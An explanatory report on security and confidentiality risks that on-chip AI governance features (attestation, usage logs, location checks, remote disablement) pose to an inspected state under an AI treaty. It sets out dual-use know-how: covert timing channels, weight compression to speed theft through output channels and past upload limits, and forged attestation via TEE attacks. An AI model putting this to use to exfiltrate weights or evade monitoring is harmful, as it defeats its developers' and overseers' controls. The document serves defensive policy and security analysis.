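# Leakage of model weights, algorithms and workload data through on-chip AI governance mechanisms

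## What an inspected state fears from governance features in AI chips

AI chips can carry features that let an outside party check or limit what their owner does with them. Such a feature might prove a chip's identity, count its calculations, estimate its location, or stop it from working without permission. The idea took shape in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The report called these features "on-chip governance mechanisms" and identified enforcing US export controls as their most promising early use. A second use would be verifying international agreements on AI, with one state relying on chips inside a rival's data centres for evidence that the rival is complying. The rival has to consider what those chips could reveal about it, and what a foreign government could do to it through them.

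Suppose a state runs ten thousand American-designed chips. It has signed an agreement not to train any AI model with more than a set number of operations, and the other signatories ask it to switch on the chips' reporting features so that they can check. The computers that contain these chips also hold the state's best model, some of its intelligence agency's data and the code of several companies. If the state refuses, the other signatories may suspect it of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation. If the state agrees, hardware designed by a foreign company will send reports about its most sensitive computers to a foreign government.

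Few states can avoid the problem by making their own chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

The inspector is the party that checks whether the inspected state complies. Technical papers call the inspected state the Prover and the inspector the Verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the conflict between them as a transparency-security tradeoff, because states believe that the openness needed to show compliance also makes them less secure.

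### The chip and its signed statements

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most familiar kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Developers of the most advanced models link very large numbers of these chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of more than 100,000. Everything a thief would want passes through the chips: the training data, the code and the model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

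A root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its secret key, and the chip's reports about itself are reliable only if this part is. The secret key produces digital signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check but only the holder of the secret key can make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this works on the H100. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, and at start-up the chip checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. As long as this check works, the chip will reject firmware written by its owner, but the manufacturer can sign a new version at any time.

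Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware or software it runs. In Nvidia's version for owners of its data-centre chips, a small program on the server requests measurements of the GPU's current configuration. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Because Nvidia both supplies the key and checks the measurements, anyone relying on a pass has to trust Nvidia.

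### Four features and the treaty questions they answer

Attestation lets an inspector check that a chip is the one the other side declared and that it is running the firmware both sides agreed on. Without that check, the inspector can't rely much on anything else the chip reports.

Usage logging records how much computing a chip has done, and of what kind. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power, though its designers meant them for debugging. More ambitious schemes would tie the log to a particular model. In one that Ansari describes, the firmware saves a snapshot of the model weights from time to time and records a hash of it, a short digest that inspectors can later check against the weights the state declares.

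Location verification shows whether a chip is still where its owner said it would be. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places narrow the area further.

Remote disablement is meant for use after a violation. It usually relies on an operating licence, a signed permission that expires and that the chip needs to keep working at full speed. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari summarises, a GPU whose licence lapses drops to 1% of its performance. The inspector can therefore disable a chip by declining to renew its licence, without sending a shutdown order.

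Proposals for AI treaties differ in which of these measures they include. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports of computing use, four include on-chip verification, and four include kill switches. A state could therefore join some of the proposed agreements without accepting a kill switch that others control.

### Certification and authentication

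When one side's equipment goes into the other side's facility, each side needs a different assurance. The inspected state needs certification, which is assurance that the equipment will not leak its secrets or harm it. The inspector needs authentication, which is assurance that the equipment is genuine and reports truthfully. These terms come from nuclear-warhead inspection. (In ordinary computer security, "authentication" means checking a user's identity.) *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two conflicted under the New START treaty. An inspecting country had to send its equipment 30 days ahead, let the host partly disassemble it, and leave it in the host's storage between uses. These requirements reassured the host but also gave it chances to tamper with the equipment.

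The supplier of an AI chip trusts the device, but the other side has little reason to. If the chip comes from the inspector's country, the inspector starts out confident in the root of trust, while the inspected state has a chip with 80 billion transistors that it did not design and a secret key that it cannot read. If the inspected state makes its own chips, it knows what it built, but the inspector has to consider that the chip may sign false reports. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any verification that relies on the chips themselves.

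Physical possession also gives the inspected state an advantage, but not enough to offset the manufacturer's. The state has the chips in its own building and can attack them with lasers, voltage glitches or microscopic circuit editing. Ansari argues that the more elaborate physical attacks do not scale, because someone has to repeat them on thousands of individual chips. A manufacturer that puts a backdoor into the design changes every chip in the production run at once.

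Measures that strengthen one assurance can weaken the other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that verifies claims about how the chip is used and can enforce rules on it. The enclosure wipes its secrets, and may destroy its own fuses, when it detects an intrusion. This helps authentication because the inspected state cannot secretly alter the contents, but it hurts certification because that state also cannot open a working unit to examine them. According to Ansari, the proposal addresses this by using published, open-source designs for the guarantee processor. Both sides can then study the designs, but someone still has to show that the finished chip matches them.

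Separate monitoring devices ease the conflict somewhat. Baker and colleagues consider network taps, which intercept the data that passes between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Both sides could examine a simple device together before installation, and some versions would work with chips already in use. The data would still need confidential analysis, perhaps in a small trusted cluster that both sides have secured.

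### Three dangers

Even when every device works as both sides intended, the agreed report may contain too much. Negotiators might accept a frequent power reading as harmless, and an analyst might later use it to work out when a training run began and how long it lasted. The reading would be a side channel, an unintended trace of a computation from which someone can infer secrets. Encryption does not remove the problem. According to an industry group that Ansari cites, power measurements can be used to attack even confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep code and data encrypted and isolated from a machine's operator. The remedy lies largely in the terms of the agreement, which can call for fewer measurements, coarser ones, or longer intervals between them.

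A device may also secretly send more than the agreement allows through a covert channel, which is a way to send information deliberately through something not meant to carry it. For example, a chip that must answer a daily location check could signal a one by answering a fraction of a millisecond late and a zero by answering on time. An official who read every answer would find nothing wrong, because each answer would be correct. Carefully specifying what the device reports does not prevent this, so the inspected state has to examine the device itself or put its own equipment in the communication path to remove variations that could carry a message.

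The remaining danger is that the device accepts commands that harm its host. A state could lose its computing capacity during a crisis even if no secrets leaked. The obvious route is refusing to renew a licence. A firmware update is another, because new firmware can change how a chip behaves and what it reports. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since it would give whoever controls it leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, which would lower the risk of abuse by one government but would not help a state that expects the others to act together.

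### Three adversaries

An inspected state owns the chips, so it worries about those who built the governance feature, those who receive its reports, and those who might break into either. Most writing on chip governance instead treats the chip's owner as the attacker. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, and Ansari ranks attackers by how well they could defeat one.

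The manufacturer has the deepest access because it designs the circuits and signs the firmware, and its own government may be able to compel its help. Suspicion of manufacturers already affects trade. The American Bazaar reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in for questioning about possible backdoors.

An inspector has less control over the silicon, but it has a right to the reports and can collect them for years. It may also supply monitoring devices of its own. If the inspected state catches it stealing, the agreement may collapse and the inspector would lose its view of the rival's data centres. That risk gives the inspector a reason for restraint, though how strong a reason depends on what there is to steal.

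A third party that breaks in, such as a state outside the agreement or a criminal group, has no such stake. It would target the places where the system concentrates information or authority, such as the inspector's archive of reports or the computer that signs licences. Even an inspected state that fully trusts the inspector's intentions must therefore consider how well the inspector secures its servers.

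These adversaries can overlap. If the United States is also the inspector in the example of the ten thousand American-designed chips, the inspected state would be prudent to assume that the manufacturer and the inspector can cooperate. The table gives an example of each danger from each adversary.

| Danger | Manufacturer | Inspector | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreed report contains too much | Studies data that chips send to its own service | Combines years of reports to infer secret projects | Steals the archive of reports |
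| The device sends more than agreed | Builds in a hidden circuit or firmware routine | Alters a monitoring device before installation | Plants malicious code in the reporting software |
| The device accepts harmful commands | Signs firmware that slows or stops the chips | Withholds licences during a dispute | Steals the signing key and issues its own commands |

### What exists in late 2026

Most of these features are proposals or early products. Attestation is the most mature, and data-centre operators can already use it through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that also collects data on power, temperature, utilisation and errors. The service's attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The program that collects the data is open source, so customers can read the code to see what it gathers, but they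 cannot check the chip itself in the same way.

Usage logs of this kind suit an owner monitoring its own machines, but convincing a rival would require logs that the owner can't tamper with. Ansari graded 20 mechanisms by readiness and placed tamper-resistant on-chip metering among those that still need research and development, because the existing counters are accessible through firmware and were not designed to resist a hostile owner.

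Location checks have moved faster. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia's software estimates which country a chip is in partly from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia first presented this as optional. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neocloud" providers (specialist AI chip rental companies) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia said the service covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number was growing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

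US law may soon increase the number. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, though it was not yet law. These are one country's rules for its own exports, and no inspected state is involved in negotiating what the reports contain.

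Remote disablement for treaty purposes exists only as a set of designs. Nvidia told CNBC that its fleet software contains no kill switch (report reposted by Vietnam Star). CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequately secure on-chip mechanisms, and Ansari allows another four years for such chips to become widespread.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious work. A large part of that work is protecting the inspected state's secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it for state secrets because its makers did not design it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

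## Which secrets are at stake and how many bits each takes to steal

The secrets inside a data centre range in size from many terabytes to a single number. Baker and colleagues say that verification has to protect sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code". An inspected state would also want to protect what its users type, where its data centres are and how many chips it owns. A thief working through a governance feature must send the secret out over the feature's connection, so a slow connection makes the largest secrets impractical to steal but barely delays the theft of the smallest.

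### Measuring the secrets

Public models give a good idea of how large weights are. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). The model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), most stored in about 4 bits each. The US company Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" in its February 2026 risk report. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, is therefore a slightly low round figure for a leading model.

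A state that builds on a public model has a much smaller secret to protect. It can download the model, train a small add-on called an adapter on its own data, and keep only the adapter private. The 2026 post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts a typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes.

Training data can take up more space than the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen2 model on 7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At two bytes per token, that is 14 terabytes. But a spy may want only one training document or one user's prompt, and a 500-word page is 24,000 bits.

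Hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, are even smaller. Moonshot AI summarises Kimi K3's design in about twenty lines, including its 93 layers and 896 "experts" (sub-networks), of which 16 process each token.

Identifying a location to within a 100-metre square takes 36 bits, enough to number all of the about 51 billion such squares on the Earth's surface. A rival that already has a list of 1,000 suspected sites needs just 10 bits to learn which one is real. For fleet size, 25 bits are enough, since they can express any number up to 33 million, which is more than all the frontier AI chips in the world.

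The table gives the time each theft would take at two rates. The first is 1 kbit/s (1,000 bits per second), about a fiftieth of the speed of a late-1990s telephone modem. The second is 1 kbit per day. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a large data centre could still leak data at about that rate through faked hardware failures after a gateway has filtered its traffic. The sizes for code, algorithms and hyperparameters are illustrative.

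| Secret | Assumed size | Bits | Time at 1 kbit/s | Time at 1 kbit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 14 TB | 1.1 × 10^14 | 3,550 years | 307 million years |
| Weights of a leading model | 1 TB | 8 × 10^12 | 254 years | 22 million years |
| Private adapter for a public model | 100 MB | 8 × 10^8 | 9 days | 2,190 years |
| Training code | 10 MB | 8 × 10^7 | 22 hours | 219 years |
| Description of an algorithm | 10 kB | 80,000 | 80 seconds | 80 days |
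| One page of a user's text | 500 words | 24,000 | 24 seconds | 24 days |
| Hyperparameters | 20 numbers of 32 bits | 640 | 0.6 seconds | 15 hours |
| Location of a site | One 100 m square on Earth | 36 | 0.04 seconds | 52 minutes |
| Fleet size | Exact number of chips | 25 | 0.03 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Shutdown command | Yes or no | 1, inbound | Outgoing cap irrelevant | Outgoing cap irrelevant |

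These times assume that the thief controls every bit sent and that every bit arrives intact. A real hidden channel would be slower, because the thief would have to repeat parts of the message to correct errors.

### What a cap on outgoing data protects

Capping the inspection equipment's data rate at about 25 kbit/s would keep a 1 TB model safe for ten years and leave plenty of room for routine reports. Protecting a 10 kB description of an algorithm for the same period would require a cap of 22 bits a day. An ordinary digital signature takes about 512 bits, so the chip could not send even one signed report a day under that cap, though a thief might be able to use only some of those bits to leak data.

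No practical cap on outgoing data protects a location. Cankaya and colleagues consider it "likely futile" to try to stop every bit from escaping. They were concerned with an inspected state smuggling results past an inspector, but an inspected state faces the same difficulty when it tries to contain a foreign device. It can instead keep the secret away from the device altogether, since a chip that has no information about its location cannot report it, however much data it sends.

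Such a cap does not protect against sabotage, because the harmful message travels into the chip. A shutdown command needs only one bit, and letting an operating licence lapse needs none. To prevent sabotage, the inspected state has to control which instructions the chip follows.

A secret takes fewer bits to steal when the thief already knows most of it. A laboratory with eight theories about how a rival improved its model needs three bits to learn which theory is right. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) tested a version of this idea with two of Anthropic's models. The weaker model, Haiku, attempted a problem, asked the stronger Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and then revised its answer. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

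Most of that improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. When Haiku answered its own questions in a control experiment, it still recovered 19% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23% when Opus answered. The improvement is therefore only modest evidence that ten bits can transfer much expertise.

### Upload limits as a defence for weights

AI companies have a related problem, since they need to send answers to customers without letting an intruder send out the model. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) proposes limiting how much data the cable out of a data centre can carry. Because the weights are so large, even an intruder who controls every computer inside would then need a long time to send them out.

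Greenblatt expected the data that a company must send out to be surprisingly small. A company that trains its best model for maximum capability uses roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter. If customers then generated vastly more text than that, the company would have done better to spend more on training. The text a leading model generates over its lifetime might therefore be similar in size to the model, or perhaps a few orders of magnitude larger. Prompts don't count towards the limit on outgoing data because they travel inwards.

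Compression would reduce the outgoing data further. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre holds the valuable model, and an outer one holds a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The inner centre also has a copy of the weaker model, which predicts each next word of the answer. The inner centre sends only the information needed to correct those predictions, so predictable words add almost no data, and the outer centre reconstructs the full answer for the customer. Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee.

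When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing data and help security staff notice and block unusual transfers. The company hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that it would probably detect a thief before the weights had left. Nine months later, Anthropic said in a risk report that its protections covered most non-state attackers. But nation-state attackers with novel techniques, whom an inspected state has to plan for, were out of scope.

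Heavy use has also made the gap between a model's size and its daily text output smaller than Greenblatt hoped. The post on text compression estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text per day, roughly the size of a leading model. This estimate is rough because it scales up from traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. An upload limit just high enough for that traffic would delay a thief by one day. Compressing the text with a small language model would lengthen the delay to about five days, or ten if that model were specialised for different topics. If the limit were set for 1 GB of customer traffic a day without compression, a thief could steal a private 100 MB adapter in 2.4 hours.

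Inspection traffic is easier to limit because the reports are short. If the governance equipment has its own line, the inspected state can cap that line's bandwidth at a tiny fraction of what customers need. It must still keep a compromised chip from using the customers' line, where the chip could hide far more data in model outputs.

### How compressing the weights erodes the margin

A thief can also compress the weights, and can accept a damaged copy that takes weeks to repair, whereas ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently. Brown and colleagues divided a model's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, then repeated the process on the remaining errors. They then decompressed the model and trained it further to restore its abilities.

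This worked well on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B. Brown and colleagues reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights that received the same repair training scored no better than chance, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed copy. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received much less repair training. For the largest compression figure, 160-fold on a 70-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test what the model could still do.

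They also estimated how many days a theft through customer accounts would take:

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

Here M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, a thief with 200,000 accounts who can use a tenth of the output would need 6,000 days to steal a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts that to 188 days. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, this compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25% to 83%.

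The gain is smaller for models that start out compact. Kimi K3 already stores most weights in about 4 bits each, so reducing it to 1.15 bits per weight would shrink it by a factor of three or four. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models locally, describes smaller versions that people can use without repair training. An 861 GB version chose the same next token as the original 90% of the time, and a 594 GB version did so 79% of the time. At 1 kbit/s, the 594 GB version would still take 151 years to steal.

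To be cautious, an inspected state could assume that a thief can compress the weights 100-fold. Keeping a 1 TB model safe for ten years would then require a cap of about 250 bits per second instead of 25,000, which is still enough for short reports. The state could also label its weights, which could help trace a theft but not prevent one. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model to record where and when that copy was in use. The label survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

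### Who values each secret, and for how long

For a company that sells access to its model, the weights are the product, but they lose value quickly as competitors improve. Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model in February 2026. By the end of July, anyone could download Kimi K3. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, Kimi K3 beat the later Claude Opus 4.8 on the coding test DeepSWE (67.5 to 59.0) but trailed it on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A copy of Opus 4.6 stolen in February would therefore have been worth much less to a competitor by the end of July. Weights that an intelligence service had trained on secret data could stay valuable for longer, because a rival could question the model about what it had learned.

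An algorithmic idea can be worth more per bit than anything else a company owns. Moonshot AI credits Kimi K3's new design with making training about 2.5 times more efficient than its predecessor's. Moonshot published the design, but if another company kept a similar advance secret, a message of a few pages could leak it. A thief could apply the idea to later models, and it would keep its value until competitors discovered it themselves or something better replaced it.

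Militaries and intelligence services have more reason to worry about prompts leaking. A prompt about a planned operation may be sensitive for only a few days, but one that identifies an informant can endanger that person for decades. Anthropic's Claude Gov models run on classified networks for users with security clearances. Anthropic says in its risk report that it does not monitor their use, and a foreign inspector could hardly expect more access than the developer has.

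A rival that learns the location of a large data centre can target it for years, because the state cannot easily move it. Figures for fleet size go out of date as the state buys and retires chips, though regular reports would show a rival how fast the state's capacity was growing. The power to shut the chips down lasts as long as the state depends on them, and it would be worth most to a rival in a crisis, when the state could not replace them in time.

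## What a chip's attestation report gives away

An attestation report from an Nvidia GPU contains no model weights or training data, but it can help a rival learn two of a data centre's minor secrets, how many chips it has and where they are. A rival could also draw on many reports, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service repeats attestation daily or on demand for enrolled Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

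### The check, step by step

A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the attestation procedure for the Hopper generation step by step.

1. The party that wants the check generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU has to include the nonce in its signed reply, so nobody can present last month's reply as a new one.
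2. The driver passes the request to a control processor inside the GPU. The GPU measures its firmware, the driver's low-level code, its hardware configuration, and its state at start-up and while running.
3. The GPU signs the measurements and the nonce with its attestation key. It also supplies certificates, which, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, link that key to the chip's permanent identity key.
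4. The checker follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The checker downloads Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report, and compares them with the measurements.
6. The checker issues a verdict. Nvidia's own service returns a signed token with an overall pass or fail and the details behind it.

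In confidential-computing mode, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted sessions only after the attestation check succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

### What the checking service learns

Nvidia runs the usual checking service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, in its own cloud. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a verdict contains the results of the individual tests and the GPU's model, unique identifier, driver version (such as 550.90.07) and firmware version. Other fields show whether secure boot and the debugging features are on. An optional field identifies the physical links between the GPU and the switches that connect it to other GPUs. No field describes the program the GPU is running.

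The service's privacy notice also lists network addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. Nvidia promises to delete this data when the company no longer needs it for the service, security or troubleshooting, but sets no fixed retention period.

One such record is almost harmless, but records become valuable to a rival when they are linked, which the permanent identifier makes easy. If all ten thousand chips in the earlier example report daily, the service receives 3.65 million dated records a year.

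| Item | What one report reveals | What months of reports could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | A particular chip is in use | Fleet size, purchases and retirements |
| Driver and firmware versions | Known flaws the chip may have | How quickly the state installs security updates |
| Time of arrival | The chip was on | Maintenance schedules and outages |
| Network address | The network in use, and perhaps a rough location | Movement of chips between sites |
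| Switch links | Which switches the chip connects to | How the state groups and rebuilds its clusters |

Suppose 2,000 chip identifiers from one site stop appearing in reports on the same day and never return. The chips may have failed or gone into storage, but an analyst would also consider a move to a secret site. Sending all reports through one relay would hide the sites' network addresses but not this pattern.

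Direct anonymous attestation, a kind of cryptographic signature that proves a device is genuine without identifying it, is a partial remedy. In some versions, a checker can recognise two signatures from the same device within a set period but not across periods. That would let an inspector count the chips each month without tracking any one chip from month to month. It would still reveal the fleet's size, but many agreements would require the state to declare that anyway.

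### Keeping the check at home

Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends attestation through the company's cloud. An inspected state that used this route would give the manufacturer the most information. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes an alternative in which the customer compares the measurements on its own machine. The customer still contacts Nvidia for reference values and certificate status, and Nvidia's *API Documentation* shows that each status request identifies the certificate being checked. Nvidia could therefore learn which chips a customer was checking, and when.

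A product called Trust Outpost keeps copies of the reference values and certificate statuses on the customer's premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for systems with no outside network connection, but customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. Even without a network connection, Nvidia can obtain information through the contract. Under its terms of September 2026, commercial users of its confidential-computing products must keep usage records for at least three years after their subscription, and Nvidia or an independent auditor may examine them, normally no more than once a year.

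A treaty could use the same technology with less disclosure. Both sides could agree on a checking program and a dated set of reference values, then run the program inside the inspected state's data centre. The program could release only a total, such as "9,998 of 10,000 chips passed", and keep the chip identifiers in a sealed local record for use in a dispute. The inspector would need assurance that the program was the agreed one and that no chip had been counted twice.

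### Certificates for a model's code and data

To check what a chip has been computing, an inspector would need a workload certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. Confirming that the chip's firmware is genuine does not show this. To produce the certificate, a trusted program hashes the code and data, runs the training, and hashes the finished weights. The hardware then signs the hashes together with a measurement of the trusted program.

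CNAS suggested in 2024 that a chip's user could prove how much computation or which dataset went into a training run without divulging sensitive data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on credible records of how a model was trained. *PAL*M* (2026) describes an early system that attests properties of large generative models, using an Intel processor and an H100.

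A certificate that contains plain hashes would break that promise whenever the inspector already has access to the data, because the same file always produces the same hash. Suppose a state has built its military assistant on one of three public models, whose hashes, shortened here to four digits, are 4471, 9026 and 1358. If the certificate contains 9026, the inspector can download the three models, hash them and see that the state used the second. Small secrets are even easier to uncover, because the inspector can guess them without having any file. Given a plain hash of the number of layers in a model, the inspector could find the number in a few hundred guesses.

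A salted commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random number, the salt:

C = H(r ‖ H(file))

Here H is the hash function, r is the salt, and ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. The state in the example picks a salt and obtains a commitment of, say, 6613. Hashing the three public models no longer produces a match. To test a guess, the inspector would need the salt, and a 256-bit salt has about 10^77 possible values. The state also cannot substitute another model later, because with full-length hashes it could not feasibly find a different file and salt that give the same commitment. When a check is due, the state gives the file and the salt to a program that both sides trust, which recomputes the commitment.

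The protection depends on how the state handles the salt. The salt has to stay secret, unlike the salts websites use for passwords, which are usually stored beside the hash. It also has to be long, because with a 20-bit salt the inspector would need only about three million short calculations to test all three models, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. If the state used the same salt twice, two matching commitments would reveal that two training runs had used the same data. The state should generate the salt on equipment it trusts, because a manufacturer that had weakened the GPU's random-number generator might be able to predict the salt.

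Salting hides only the contents of the files. The number and dates of the certificates would still reveal how often the state trains models, and a malicious chip could hide secret bits in the signature. The measurement of the trusted program can also leak information, because it is an unsalted hash. If it covered the state's own training code, the inspector would see every time that code changed. The state can avoid this by measuring only a published program that both sides agreed on, which then loads the secret code and commits to it with a salt.

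### The power to revoke

Nvidia issues the certificates and can revoke them. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a driver or firmware version with a revoked certificate is no longer usable and that users must switch to another version. Revoking a device certificate affects a single chip. Nvidia doesn't have to send the chip anything in either case, and the chip can keep computing as before. But it will fail its next attestation check, and customers who trust only attested GPUs will stop sending it data.

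The consequences could be more serious under an international agreement that treated chips without valid attestation as undeclared. A change to a database in the United States could then make a compliant state suddenly appear to be in violation. The state would still have its computing capacity, unlike a state whose operating licences had lapsed, but it could no longer prove its compliance.

An agreement can't forbid revocation outright, because someone who steals a key can sign false reports until checkers stop accepting the key. The agreement could require a stated reason and a notice period, and let inspectors examine the affected chips in person before drawing any conclusion. A joint body could also keep the agreement's own list of revoked certificates, separate from the one Nvidia keeps for its customers.

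Whoever holds the root certificate's secret key could also certify an attestation key that belongs to no chip. Ordinary software could then pass for a genuine, protected GPU and receive data from anyone who relied on the attestation check. This threatens the inspected state mainly when it sends secrets to a machine outside its control.

### Attacks on the processors next to the GPU

Researchers have shown that stealing attestation keys can be cheap. Confidential computing on the H100 requires a central processor with its own protection (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). The main options are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypt the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer within a server) so that the server's operator can't read it. Most of the attacks from 2025 and 2026 were on these two systems and on SGX, an older Intel system.

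Three attacks in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory and its socket. One of them, WireTap, only read the memory traffic (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*), and the extraction took under 45 minutes (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*). Another, Battering RAM, which the Belgian university KU Leuven announced, redirected memory accesses.

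*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third attack, first disclosed in October 2025, which extended the listening method to newer DDR5 memory. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so a listener can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them later. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key this way and could then sign false reports. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU workloads unprotected and still pass the check without breaking the GPU.

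Two more attacks followed in September 2026. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes the memory discard selected updates. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, they used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode and read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurements of a legitimate one. *Mior* (2026) needs no added hardware. An attacker who controls the server's system software interferes with the start-up of AMD's security processor, so its memory protections are not set up.

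| Attack | Reported by | Access | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SecurityWeek | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven | Physical | Under €50 | Data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Chuang and colleagues | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
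| DDRop | De Meulemeester and colleagues | One brief visit, then control of the server's software | $159 | Contents of an Intel virtual machine; forged attestation |
| Mior | *Mior* | Control of the server's software | None | Contents of an AMD virtual machine; forged attestation |

Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work priced such memory equipment at about $170,000. The chipmakers did not dispute the 2025 results. In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel reaffirmed that its products do not protect against physical attacks of this type. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD took the same position on Battering RAM, which no software or firmware update can fix. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

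The H100 leaves its memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attack could expose data on those links, though the equipment to decode it may be hard to get. Blackwell chips encrypt the links.

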